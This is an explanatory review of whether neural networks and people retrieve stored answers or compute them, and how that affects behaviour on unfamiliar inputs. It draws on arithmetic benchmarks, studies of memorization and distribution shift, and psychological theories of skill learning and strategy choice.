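# Retrieval and computation in trained neural networks, and behaviour outside the training distribution

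## What is the difference between retrieving an answer and computing it?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the network's outputs fit a body of examples. A large language model is a neural network that learns from text to predict what comes next, and it can have trillions of weights. When a network gives a right answer, it may have retrieved an answer stored in its weights for that particular question, or it may have computed the answer by steps that would also work for other questions. People do both. Most adults remember 7 × 8 but have to work out 17 × 8, and psychologists were studying how learners move from working out answers to remembering them decades before language models existed.

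Someone who sees only a correct answer can't tell whether the model retrieved it or computed it. This becomes a practical problem when the questions change, because a sound procedure works for every question of its kind and a remembered answer works only for its own. Whether a model retrieved or computed its answers may therefore affect how well a record of a thousand correct test answers, or a thousand refusals of dangerous requests, predicts its response to an unfamiliar question or request.

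*Retrieval* means producing an answer by recalling a stored association with the particular input. *Computation* means producing an answer by applying steps that also work on inputs never seen before. A *heuristic* lies between the two, as a partial rule that works on some range of inputs. Retrieval here uses only what training has left in the weights, but engineers often use the word for a search system that finds outside documents and puts them into the model's prompt. *TF-Engram* (2026), a design for adding memory to language models, contrasts that practice, which feeds the model raw text, with memory that acts directly on the model's internal state.

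Some answers can only be retrieved. No procedure leads from the word "France" to the word "Paris", so a network that knows the capital must have stored it. English past tenses require both retrieval and computation, because a rule turns "jump" into "jumped" but "went" has to be remembered. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) use these examples in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* to argue that a good learner must do both at once. They also give the example of addition, where either strategy would work but the two would require very different amounts of resources.

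### Two ways to add

One way to answer 4,738 + 2,685 is to look it up in a table of every sum of two four-digit numbers. There are 9,000 four-digit numbers, so the table has 9,000 × 9,000 = 81 million entries, or roughly half that if 2,685 + 4,738 counts as the same sum. The table answers any question it covers in a single step, but it doesn't contain 47,381 + 26,850. Covering five-digit numbers takes another 8.1 billion entries. Each further digit multiplies the number of entries by a hundred, so ten-digit numbers need 81 billion billion.

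The schoolbook method needs far less stored information. To add 4,738 and 2,685, you write one number under the other and work from the right: 8 + 5 is 13, so you write 3 and carry 1; 3 + 8 + 1 is 12, so you write 2 and carry 1; 7 + 6 + 1 is 14, so you write 4 and carry 1; 4 + 2 + 1 is 7. The answer is 7,423. The only facts you need are the sums of two digits. The 100 pairs of digits, each with and without a carried 1, make 200 entries. You also need instructions for lining up the columns, moving left and carrying. The same entries and instructions work for numbers of any length.

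Column addition still involves retrieval. Someone working out a four-digit sum this way remembers the digit sums, such as 8 + 5, and combines them to get a total they had not memorised. So computation consists of small retrievals that a procedure puts in order, and whether an answer counts as retrieved or computed depends on how large a piece of the calculation one is asking about.

The table and the procedure give the same answers on all 81 million stored sums, so no test limited to those sums can tell them apart. Telling them apart requires either testing a sum outside the table or looking inside the machine.

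A learner can use both retrieval and computation. It might store a few thousand common sums and compute the others, or retrieval and computation might both contribute to the same answer. The *strategy mixture* is the share of inputs each strategy handles, or the share of influence each has on a single answer. *Strategy selection* is whatever determines which strategy controls the answer to a given input.

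Heuristics complicate the distinction between retrieval and computation. Rounding the two numbers to 4,700 and 2,700 puts the answer within 100 of 7,400. Adding the final digits, 8 and 5, shows that it ends in 3. Both rules work on sums whose answers haven't been stored, but together they leave twenty candidates, from 7,303 to 7,493. A learner with enough partial rules of this kind could look much like one that had mastered the full procedure, and language models do use such rules when they add.

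### Inside a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design with a small number of repeating parts. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words, or pieces of words and numbers) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. That list then passes through a stack of *layers*, dozens of them in a large model. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the rule for one layer, leaving aside a rescaling step:

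h_new = h_old + Attn(h_old) + MLP(h_old + Attn(h_old))

Here h is the *residual stream*, the running list of numbers at each token. Every part of the model reads from it and adds to it, so what an early layer writes remains available to later layers unless another part cancels it. Attn is the layer's *attention heads*, which mostly carry information from one token to another. MLP is the layer's *MLP block* (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms each token's list separately and often supplies stored facts. One can picture addition as attention heads bringing the digits of the two numbers together and an MLP block supplying the digit sums, though this is only an illustration. A *circuit* is the subset of these parts that carries out a given task.

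A transformer has no built-in lookup table. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* that it has to imitate lookup with the same multiplications and additions it uses for everything else, and can use several early layers to recognise a name that spans a few tokens. Retrieval and computation therefore look alike at the level of arithmetic. They differ in how far the operation carries over to inputs outside the training distribution.

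Cheng and colleagues at Peking University and DeepSeek also built a model with a real table, which the last few tokens index directly. They kept the total number of weights fixed and moved some of the weights that are inactive on any one token into the table. Moving about 20 to 25 percent of them worked best. A 27-billion-weight model with the table beat an equally large one without it by 3.4 points on MMLU, a test of knowledge, and by 5.0 points on BBH, a test of reasoning. The larger gain on reasoning is surprising. They explain it by saying that the table handles recall that the early layers would otherwise do, which leaves more layers free for computation.

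Training usually begins with a long stage of predicting text. Developers then use *fine-tuning*, which continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own attempts, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual recipe for "reasoning models" as fine-tuning on problems with worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. All of these stages change the model's weights. A model can also pick up a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights, which is called *in-context learning*.

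A *chain of thought* is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Each written token becomes input for the next, so the model can take many more steps in sequence than it has layers, and can write down intermediate results, such as a carried 1, to use later. A model's accuracy at arithmetic can depend heavily on how much it writes before answering. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 got 14.2 percent of multiplications right with minimal reasoning and 97.8 percent with maximal reasoning. For addition, its accuracy rose from 76.6 to 98.4 percent.

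Researchers have two basic tools for looking inside a network. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on the network's internal activity to test whether it contains some piece of information, such as whether the current column produces a carry. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but Barez and colleagues stress that showing the model uses it requires an intervention. The simplest intervention is *ablation*, in which researchers remove a part of the network, or its activity, and see what stops working. *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that when some attention heads are knocked out, others begin to take over their function. Ablation can therefore mislead, because a model may still produce the same answer after losing a part it normally uses.

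### Four things called memorization

Much of the evidence about retrieval in networks goes under the name of memorization, and the word covers at least four different findings.

*Verbatim memorization* is word-for-word reproduction of a training text. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) trained models on documents about invented events, then gave them the opening of a document and checked whether they produced the last 50 tokens exactly. Because the events were invented, the models could not have learned the text elsewhere, and before training they reproduced almost none of it. With ordinary text, a model may also produce an exact match by guessing, as it might with the next lines of a multiplication table. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) separates these guesses from recall.

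A model can also memorize a fact without memorizing its wording. Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested for this by asking questions about the invented events. Verbatim and factual memorization were strongest under different conditions. Training on bare lists of the facts helped least with the questions, and training on documents in varied styles helped more. They caution that some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the fictional material in general rather than from knowledge of the individual facts. Still, retrieving a stored fact evidently need not depend on its original wording.

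Fitted *label noise* is another example of retrieval. If the training data contains "4,738 + 2,685 = 9,001", a network that gives this answer has stored it, because no rule of addition produces it. Researchers plant such errors on purpose as a clean test of storage. Farné and colleagues replace a fraction ε of the labels in a two-way classification task with coin flips. Half the flips agree with the rule by chance, so a fraction ε/2 of the labels contradict it. A learner can't distinguish a wrong label from an irregular fact such as "went", but it is evaluated differently on the two, since a good learner should keep the fact and ignore the noise.

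Finally, people infer memorization from poor performance on altered or new problems. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which the scores of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, dropped sharply on medium and hard competition problems that appeared after its training data ended. This is the weakest of the four kinds of evidence, because a heuristic can fail in the same way and can also succeed unexpectedly.

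*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) shows how easily retrieval and computation get confused. The task is to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. With every noun deleted, the systems that answered directly kept 36 to 72 percent of their above-chance performance on MNLI, an old and widely copied benchmark, but only 14 to 29 percent on ANLI, whose items were written to fool strong models. Exposure to the text during training did not predict which items the models still answered correctly, which suggests that they were not simply recognising MNLI items they had seen. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis then wrote new items that no model could have seen. All eight language models kept more of their performance on items in MNLI's style than on items without its cues, such as a negation in the second sentence, which tends to go with contradiction.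 When the small words that carry these cues were deleted, the advantage reversed. The models were using heuristics, which a test that only altered old items would not have revealed.

### Four kinds of distribution shift

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs a learner was trained on and those it now receives. An input is *out of distribution* if it differs from the training inputs in some stated respect, and it matters which. Statisticians ask whether the shift changes which inputs appear, the rule that links inputs to correct answers, or both. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) classifies experiments on language models this way. A slightly finer division is useful for retrieval and computation.

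**New items.** If a network is trained on 80 million of the 81 million sums of two four-digit numbers, chosen at random, and tested on the remaining million, there is no distribution shift, but a pure lookup table would still fail the test. Researchers often make new items by editing old ones. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) changes a single number in a word problem, because a model relying on memory may still give the old answer. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) raises the concern that new numbers make a new problem. Changing 4,111 + 2,222 to 4,738 + 2,685, for example, adds three carries.

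**Longer or harder items.** Suppose the learner trained on four-digit sums is now given twenty-digit ones. The column method should still work if the learner makes no slips. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of 2025 to add numbers of 1 to 100 digits and write only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100 percent as the numbers grew, except for a model that could run code. Most of the errors came from misaligning columns or from wrongly deciding whether to carry when a column came to 9 or 10. The carrying errors looked largely independent of one another. If each such column goes wrong with probability p, a sum with n of them has no carrying errors with probability (1 − p)^n, which is about 82 percent for p = 1 percent and n = 20. Falling accuracy on longer sums therefore doesn't prove that a model is using a lookup table, since a procedure with a small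 error rate at each step would produce the same pattern.

A problem can be reworded without changing the sum. For example, "What is 4,738 + 2,685?" can become "A library has 4,738 books and buys 2,685 more. How many does it have now?" In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) expanded 100 school maths problems into 4,473 test items and ran them on four models. The stronger models handled paraphrase, typing errors and odd formatting well. All four broke down when the prompt contained conflicting instructions, which test how a model identifies its task more than how it handles wording.

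**A changed rule.** In base 9 the digits run from 0 to 8 and a column carries at nine, so 4738 + 2685 is now 7534. Every entry in the old table that involved a carry is wrong. The column method still works, but the learner must replace the 200 digit sums with 162 new ones and carry at nine instead of ten. This test is harder than the others because the learner must change parts of a procedure while keeping the rest. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) introduced it for language models, with two-digit addition in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16.

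Newer models do better, though unevenly. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight reasoning models 32 attempts at each problem, with numbers of up to ten digits. Every base 10 addition was solved at least once. In base 7 multiplication, the hardest of the four conditions, an average of 40 percent of the problems went unsolved in all 32 attempts. The smallest model solved 8 percent of three-digit base 7 additions on the first attempt and 98 percent within 32, so a low first-attempt score did not always mean that the method was missing.

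Researchers disagree about what a failure under a changed rule proves. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) argues that models that failed puzzles set in a scrambled alphabet could reason by analogy but lacked one component skill, counting along a list. Nguyen and colleagues found another cause of failure in small reasoning models given sums such as 6 + 3 in base 7. By default, the models mostly worked straight through without checking. Making them begin with a word like "Okay", which tends to set off a longer and more self-critical chain of thought, improved performance by as much as 60 percent. The models could therefore do more of the arithmetic than their default answers showed, and they failed partly because of the strategy they chose.

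## How do people shift from computing answers to remembering them?

Children usually learn to add by counting. A beginner works out 4 + 3 by counting up to seven, which is slow but gives the right answer if the child counts correctly. After enough practice, the same child just says "seven". Logan (1988) explained this change in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* by proposing that the child has a general procedure from the start, which he calls the algorithm, and that practice adds a growing store of remembered answers. His explanation does not assume that the counting itself gets faster.

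The theory makes three assumptions. Paying attention to a problem is enough to store something about it, even if the person isn't trying to learn. Paying attention also triggers an attempt to recall whatever the person has stored about that problem, though the attempt may fail. And each encounter leaves a separate record, called an *instance*, so someone who has solved 4 + 3 fifty times has fifty records of it rather than one strong one.

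When the problem comes up again, the algorithm and the retrieval of every instance start at the same time, and whichever finishes first supplies the answer. The number of instances changes, but the algorithm and each individual retrieval take as long as they did before.

### Why more instances make a faster answer

Adding runners of the same ability to a race makes the winner faster on average, for the same reason that rolling more dice makes the lowest roll lower. One die averages 3.5. The lower of two dice averages about 2.5, the lowest of four about 1.8, and the lowest of ten about 1.2. Each extra die is another chance of a low number, but the gains shrink because a lower best roll is harder to beat.

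Retrieval times work in the same way. Suppose the time to retrieve one instance follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 4 seconds. The chance that a given instance has not been retrieved after t seconds is e^(−t/4). With N independent instances, the chance that none has been retrieved is e^(−Nt/4), so the fastest retrieval time has an exponential distribution with a mean of 4/N seconds. If an algorithm always takes 2 seconds, memory gives the answer first when at least one instance is retrieved within that time. The probability of this is 1 − e^(−N/2).

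| Stored instances | Mean time of the fastest retrieval | Trials that memory wins | Mean time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0% | 2.0 s |
| 1 | 4.0 s | 39% | 1.6 s |
| 4 | 1.0 s | 86% | 0.9 s |
| 10 | 0.4 s | 99% | 0.4 s |

Retrieving a single instance takes twice as long as the algorithm on average, but it still shortens the mean time to answer. Retrieval sometimes finishes first, and when it doesn't, the algorithm has already produced the answer.

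Psychologists already knew that practice speeds up almost any task, from rolling cigars to proving geometry theorems, along a curve of the form

RT = a + bN^(−c)

where RT is the response time, N is the number of practice trials, a is the fastest time the person could ever reach, b is the amount that practice can remove, and c is the rate of learning. This is the *power law of practice*. In the example above, retrieval alone follows it with a = 0, b = 4 and c = 1. Logan proved that the fastest of N retrievals follows such a curve for a broad class of distributions, with c depending on the distribution. He also derived a prediction that no other theory of skill made at the time: the standard deviation of the response times should shrink at the same rate c as their mean. In the exponential case this is easy to see, because the mean and the standard deviation are both 4/N.

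Strictly, the proof covers only retrieval, and the algorithm distorts the curve while it still wins some races. Logan simulated races with algorithms of various speeds and found that the distortion was small. Averaged over all the simulations, the algorithm won only 21 percent of trials by the sixteenth presentation.

### Arithmetic with letters

Adults already know the answers to simple sums by heart, so Logan used a kind of arithmetic they had never practised. In *alphabet arithmetic*, a person judges whether an equation such as A + 2 = C is true, where "+ 2" means two letters further on. Beginners count through the alphabet and take about a second plus 400 to 500 milliseconds for each letter counted.

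Logan's participants practised 80 of these equations, 72 times each, over 12 sessions. For true equations with + 2, the fitted curve for response time was roughly RT = 384 + 2,052 × N^(−0.317) milliseconds, which gives 2.4 seconds on the first trial and 0.9 on the last. The curve falls by about 400 milliseconds from the first trial to the second, and by about 130 over the final 36 trials. By the end, equations with + 5 took hardly longer than equations with + 2, whereas someone still counting at the original pace would have needed more than a second extra for them.

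The mean and the standard deviation fell together about as the theory predicts for the + 2, + 3 and + 4 equations. For + 5, the curve broke at around the 24th presentation, and people learned faster after that. Several participants said that they had set out to memorise the + 5 equations because they were the hardest. Logan did the same when he tried the task himself, remembering A + 5 = F through the name of the psychologist A. F. Sanders. This conflicts with a strict version of the theory, in which remembered answers are a by-product of attention and accumulate at the same rate for every problem.

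Logan tested the assumption of separate instances directly, because a single association that grew stronger with practice could also speed up answers. Some people alternated between judging whether a letter string was a word and judging whether the same string was pronounceable. They gained less speed from repetition than people who only judged whether the strings were words, but they were just as good at estimating how often each string had appeared. If the conflicting judgements had cancelled out in one shared association, their estimates should have been less accurate. Logan admitted that a theory that included both associative strength and separate records could also explain the result.

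### Does memory really race the algorithm?

Rickard (1997), in *Bending the Power Law*, agreed that practice shifts people from using an algorithm to remembering answers, but rejected the idea that the two race. In his *component power laws* theory, repetition strengthens one association per problem, and a person completes only one strategy on each trial. The algorithm is a chain of small retrievals, like the digit sums in column addition. Two retrievals therefore compete, one for the algorithm's first step and one for the final answer, and the one that wins suppresses the other.

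Rickard tested this with an invented operation, *pound arithmetic*. To find 4 # 17, you subtract 4 from 17 to get 13, add 1 to get 14, and add that to 17 to get 31. Eighteen students practised 12 such problems 90 times each. On a third of the trials, they then reported whether they had used the algorithm, retrieved the answer or done something else. By about the 60th exposure to a problem, they reported retrieval nearly every time. For 41 percent of the individual problems, students reported using the algorithm on every trial they were asked about up to some point, and retrieval on every one after it.

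If people use one strategy at a time, the average response time is a mixture:

RT = P × RT(algorithm) + (1 − P) × RT(retrieval)

where P is the share of trials on which they compute. Suppose computing takes 4 seconds and remembering takes 1. Halfway through the switch the average is 2.5 seconds, although no answer takes 2.5 seconds, and the standard deviation has jumped to 1.5 seconds because the answers fall into two clumps. A smooth power curve for the average, with the spread shrinking in step, is then not to be expected.

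Rickard's data looked like this mixture. The overall averages departed systematically from a power curve, but the trials students computed and the trials they answered from memory each followed their own power curve. For 16 of the 18 students, the mean also fell at a faster rate than the standard deviation, whereas under instance theory the two rates should be equal. Rickard's model had nine adjustable parameters in this experiment and Logan's had five, which made it easier for Rickard's to fit well. But in a second experiment, using alphabet arithmetic, Rickard's model had ten parameters to Logan's fifteen and still fitted slightly better.

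Another student never switched to remembering answers. He reported using the algorithm almost throughout, and his times followed a single power curve. He was one of the fastest in the group at the start and the slowest by the end. He still became much faster at the algorithm with practice, which the strict form of instance theory doesn't allow.

The claim that only one strategy runs at a time is harder to establish. When Compton and Logan (1991) asked people doing alphabet arithmetic how they got their answers, people reported counting and remembering at the same time on 24 percent of the problems. Rickard pointed out that in a follow-up with eight possible replies, only 9 percent of reports described trying both at once, and about half the participants never reported it. He suspected that people chose "both" when they couldn't tell what they had done. He also cited experiments in which people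 could not recall an answer while choosing a response to a tone. He acknowledged that nobody had yet run that experiment on memories as well practised as the ones Logan's theory is about.

### What happens on unpractised problems

If practice only stores answers to particular problems, it should help little with new ones. In a thirteenth session, Logan's participants worked with the half of the alphabet they had not trained on. They could still do the task, but their times rose sharply, and each extra letter again added about 400 milliseconds, nearly as much as it does for a beginner.

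Rickard's students had more trouble. In a test straight after practice, they made errors on 2.4 percent of the familiar problems and 28.4 percent of new ones. They did little better when a familiar problem was turned around, so that someone who had practised 4 # 17 = 31 had to fill the gap in 4 # __ = 31. The error rate on these was 25 percent, compared with only 10.9 percent in the first practice session. Perhaps the students were out of practice with the algorithm, since they had hardly used it for the last thirty rounds.

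Practice did make the algorithm faster on new problems, which took about 8 seconds in the test, compared with about 13 seconds at the beginning of practice. Neither theory predicted this general gain. Rickard thought it might come from the early trials, when many students probably still had to consult the sheet that explained the steps. On practised problems, though, the algorithm took only about 3.6 seconds by the time students stopped using it, so nearly half of the reduction in computing time was specific to those problems.

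People sometimes begin with memorised examples rather than a procedure. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997), in *The Role of Examples and Rules*, had students memorise eight facts, such as that skydiving took place on Saturday at 5 p.m. and Monday at 4 p.m. The students learned only afterwards that each fact illustrated a rule. For skydiving, the second session always comes two days later and one hour earlier. They then had to work out the day and time of one session from those of the other.

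Anderson and colleagues describe four overlapping stages. People first solve a problem by adapting a memorised example. They then put the rule into words. With more practice, applying the rule becomes a quick habit, and they no longer need to spell it out. Finally, they remember the answers to questions they have met before.

The evidence for the habit is that it worked better in one direction. After several days of going mostly one way, students became slower in reverse, even on new questions. A remembered fact or a stated rule, by contrast, can be used to get from the first time to the second or back. At the end of the second experiment, students also failed to recall 37 percent of the original examples, though they answered only 3 percent of the questions wrong. They got faster even on questions that never repeated, so stored answers can't account for all the benefit of practice.

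In the third experiment, one group practised only repeated questions, another only new questions, and a third a mixture. All three then took a final test of new questions. The repeats-only group took 11.2 seconds per answer and made 10.1 percent errors, compared with 9.6 seconds and 4.0 percent for the new-questions group and 9.0 seconds and 4.5 percent for the mixed group. The repeats-only group was significantly slower than the other two, but the difference in errors was not statistically significant. In this experiment, at least, some variety in practice preserved people's ability to use the rule, and adding repeated questions did that ability no lasting harm.

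During training, though, the mixed group made more mistakes on its new questions than the group that saw only new questions, about 8 to 10 percent against 3 to 4 percent. In some of these mistakes, students gave the remembered answer to the repeated question. Anderson and colleagues suggest that people sometimes did this without checking that the answer fitted. The students had a working rule but used a remembered answer on a question that only resembled the original, which is a different kind of failure from being slow on something unfamiliar.

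### Do adults remember 4 + 3, or count very fast?

Most psychologists have assumed that educated adults remember the answers to small sums. In 2013 Pierre Barrouillet and Catherine Thevenot challenged this assumption by measuring how quickly 92 adults added numbers from 1 to 4. Excluding *ties* such as 3 + 3, response time rose steadily, by about 20 milliseconds for each unit of the total, as it would if people were counting extremely quickly.

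Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2016), in *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving*, repeated the work with 90 adults and all the sums from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9. The main figures here come from Chen and Campbell (2017). Their paper, *"Compacted" procedures for adults' simple addition*, rejects the 2016 study's conclusion. The crucial group was the 51 people who said that they always retrieved the answers to the smallest sums, those with both numbers at most 4. Their times on these sums still rose by 46 milliseconds per unit, but did not rise for larger sums with totals from 7 to 10.

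Uittenhove and colleagues concluded that people count through the smallest sums too fast to notice, and so mistake the result for a memory. On this account, the limit of 4 comes from attention, which can hold about four items at once. The timing is plausible, since counting to seven at 46 milliseconds a step takes about a third of a second, and these people needed about 0.8 seconds for a small sum. A quick answer therefore doesn't prove retrieval, even when the person is sure they remembered it.

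Chen and Campbell replied that a steady rise doesn't prove counting either. In a model Campbell published in 1995, related facts compete during retrieval, and large numbers are easier to confuse than small ones, as 8 and 9 are more alike than 1 and 2. Larger sums therefore take longer to retrieve. The model involves no counting, yet when it was extended to include sums with 1, the times it produced for the twelve smallest sums correlated at 0.96 with the measured times.

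They also objected to the data. Both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 require counting to five, but people were 48 milliseconds faster on 1 + 4. Participants reported their strategies only in a later session, after six rounds of practice, so some answers classed as retrieved may have come from slow, deliberate counting, and a few of these are enough to mislead. If retrieval takes 0.8 seconds and counting takes 1.8, then counting on one trial in twenty adds 50 milliseconds to the average, about as much as the whole effect per unit.

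The two sides also disagree about whether anything changes at 4. Chen and Campbell saw a straight line up to a total of 8, then a dip at 9 and 10, which they attributed to the well-known ease of sums that make 10. Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory*, answered that the line looks straight only without the sums to 9 and 10, and that these participants were no faster on sums to 10 than on sums to 9. They added that Campbell's model predicts a similar rise for all small sums, which the data do not show. Their argument seems stronger on this point, at least for this data set.

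The lack of transfer between sums is a bigger problem for the counting theory. If people count to solve both 4 + 3 and 3 + 2, they repeat many of the same steps, so practising one should speed up the other. Chen and Campbell cite a series of experiments in which it did not. The same method did detect transfer where people plainly use a rule or a count, as when they add zero or do alphabet arithmetic. Thevenot and Barrouillet's reply does not address this. In an earlier paper, Thevenot and colleagues had questioned the finding of no transfer for sums with 1, arguing that people are known to solve those by a rule, so transfer should have appeared there too.

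Newer evidence is mixed. Andras and Macizo (2026), in *Problem-size effect in 6 and 12-year-old children*, gave single-digit sums to 61 children in the first and sixth grades. The size of the numbers affected ties, such as 3 + 3, only in the first grade, but it affected other sums in both grades. They argue that this fits retrieval better than a theory with one mechanism for the very smallest sums and another for slightly larger ones. *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development*, a brain-imaging study, supports fast counting because it found that a region near the top of the brain responded more strongly to the size of very small sums as children got older. It also points out that most earlier imaging work compared slow, deliberate calculation with whatever replaced it, and so could not tell retrieval from a procedure that had become automatic.

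Researchers also dispute the evidence from alphabet arithmetic, where the case for retrieval had looked strongest. *Scrutinizing Patterns of Solution Times in Alphabet-arithmetic Tasks* reports that the flat line at the end of training depends on the problems with the largest number to add. Without them, each extra letter still adds time. Logan's participants had memorised those problems on purpose, so people may have remembered the hardest equations and kept counting through the rest, only faster. Dewi, Bagnoud and Thevenot (2021) also argue that a shift to retrieval can't be established by another timing measure, which compares false equations whose answer is among the letters counted with those whose answer is outside them. Logan's thirteenth session is less decisive than it looked too, because someone who had learned to run quickly through the first half of the alphabet could still be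 slow in much of the second.

*A Computational Model of Basic Addition Solving* (2026) simulates both kinds of learning together. Practice strengthens the link between a problem and its answer, and it also speeds up each counting step. On every problem, the model uses whichever strategy has the shorter predicted time. It reproduced the results of a three-week alphabet arithmetic experiment in which people memorised the larger problems first. This would be expected if people turn to memory where counting takes longest, but Rickard had found no such difference. His participants reported retrieval on 79 to 80 percent of trials whether they had to add 3, 5 or 7. It is unclear why the experiments disagree. Participants in one may have decided to memorise the hardest items, as Logan's participants described doing, while those in the other did not.

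By the end of the simulated training, the model used retrieval for some problems but still used counting for others. People who trained on neighbouring letters (A, B, C) got different practice at stepping from one letter to the next than people who trained on every other letter (A, C, E), and the second group relied more on retrieval. The model reproduced this difference. Its mix of strategies depended on how the training problems related to one another as well as on how often each one came up.

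## How do people choose between remembering and computing?

A child who half-remembers 4 + 3 can say the number that comes to mind or count it out. If memory and counting race, as Logan proposed, she never has to decide between them. Robert Siegler and Jeff Shrager suggested in 1984 that children do decide, by looking in memory first and counting only when the answer they find seems too doubtful. Later versions of this idea are called *strategy choice theory*.

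In the model, a child's memory links each problem to several possible answers, right and wrong. Each link has an *associative strength*, which grows when the child gives that answer to that problem. *Transitions in Strategy Choices* (Siegler, 1988) calls the distribution of strengths *peaked* when most of the strength belongs to the correct answer, and *flat* when it is spread across several answers.

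Geary and Wiley (1991), in *Cognitive Addition*, describe how a child chooses between remembering an answer and computing it. She begins with a *confidence criterion*, the strength that an answer must exceed before she will say it. She then retrieves an answer, and stronger answers are more likely to come up. If its strength exceeds the criterion, she says it. If not, she may search memory again, up to a limited number of attempts. If no answer is strong enough, she uses a *backup strategy* such as counting, which is slower but more accurate if she does it properly.

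Suppose a child has a peaked distribution of strengths for 2 + 2, with 0.80 for 4 and 0.10 each for 3 and 5. Her distribution for 4 + 3 is flat: 0.30 for 7, 0.25 for 6, 0.20 for 8, 0.15 for 5 and 0.10 for 9. Each set adds up to 1, so each strength is also the chance of retrieving that answer. She allows herself two attempts, and her criterion is 0.28.

On 2 + 2, she retrieves 4 on 80 percent of attempts and rejects 3 and 5 as too weak. The chance that both attempts fail is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent, so she answers from memory 96 percent of the time and counts the rest. On 4 + 3, only 7 is strong enough to say. The chance that she fails to retrieve it on both attempts is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 percent, so she counts about half the time. A different criterion would not affect her answers to 2 + 2 unless it fell below 0.10 or rose to 0.80, but it would have a large effect on 4 + 3.

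| Confidence criterion | Right from memory on 4 + 3 | Wrong from memory | Counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.28 | 51% | 0% | 49% |
| 0.15 | 38% | 56% | 6% |

Two people with identical memories can therefore behave quite differently. *Group differences in adult simple arithmetic* found what looks like an example among undergraduates. Some, whom it calls "perfectionists", could retrieve answers successfully when they had no choice of strategy but did so much less often when they could choose. A strict criterion would explain this.

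Each time the child answers a problem, the link between the problem and her answer gets stronger, even if she got the answer by counting. If each answer adds 0.10 to its own strength, ten correct counts on 4 + 3 raise the strength of 7 to 1.30 out of a total of 2.00, and the chance of retrieving it from 30 to 65 percent. But if her first count had wrongly ended at 8, then 8 would have become as strong an answer as 7, and strong enough to pass the criterion of 0.28.

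People who count accurately therefore come to remember the answer and no longer need to count, but counting errors also get remembered, and these wrong answers compete with the right one. Siegler found signs of this in multiplication. Children who work out 8 × 4 by adding fours often add one too many or one too few and get 36 or 28. Children make the same kinds of error when they retrieve the answer, and so do adults under time pressure. Early mistakes can be overcome, however. Siegler's multiplication program got eight of its first ten answers to 8 × 9 wrong but recovered because it kept using its backup strategy.

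### Overlapping waves

Young children use several methods to add. In 1987 Siegler timed children's answers and asked how they had solved each problem. They described five methods, and most children used at least three. They reported counting up from the larger number ("six, seven, eight, nine" for 3 + 6) on only 36 percent of trials. Psychologists had thought that first and second graders added only this way and that older children remembered the answers. Average response times supported this view, since they rose steadily with the smaller number. But the size of the smaller number accounted for 86 percent of the variation in response time on trials where children reported counting up from the larger number, and never for as much as 40 percent on trials where they reported another method. As in Rickard's experiments with adults, the averages had combined trials solved by different methods.

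Siegler came to describe development as *overlapping waves*. Children use several strategies for years, and the share of problems on which they use each one rises and falls. A child who has discovered a better method keeps using the old ones for some time, and retrieval gradually replaces them all.

In his 1988 model, retrieval is therefore one strategy among several, and the child picks a strategy before looking for an answer. Each strategy has a record of speed and accuracy, both overall and on the particular problem, and the better its record, the more likely she is to choose it. Counting up from the larger number takes one step for 9 + 1 and five for 5 + 5, while counting from one takes ten steps for either problem. Young children also find it harder to start counting from a number other than one. The model learned to count up on 9 + 1 but, for a while, to count from one on 5 + 5, as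 children do. On a problem it had never seen, it could use only each strategy's overall record.

The 1988 model chose among strategies it already had. To see how children invent new ones, Siegler and Eric Jenkins gave four- and five-year-olds seven addition problems a day for about 30 sessions. Seven of the nine children discovered counting up from the larger number. Introducing problems such as 24 + 3, which are very tedious to count from one, raised the use of this method within two sessions from 15 to 65 percent of the trials on which children counted at all. Its use stayed high when ordinary problems returned.

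Shrager and Siegler then built discovery into a simulation called *SCADS* (1998). Its choices still depend on each strategy's past speed and accuracy. As Siegler (2006) explains in *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights*, the program devotes its attention to carrying out a new strategy correctly. Once the strategy becomes routine, the program uses the spare attention to look for improvements in the steps it has just taken. If some steps are redundant, it deletes them. For example, a child who adds four and three by counting out four fingers, then three, and then all seven has counted every finger twice, so a shorter method is possible. If a strategy works better in a certain order, the program creates a version that always uses that order.

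Some of these changes produce nonsense, such as counting the first number twice and ignoring the second. SCADS rejects these without trying them because they violate its *goal sketch*, the requirement that both numbers contribute to the total. The simulation discovered the same strategies as children, in the same order.

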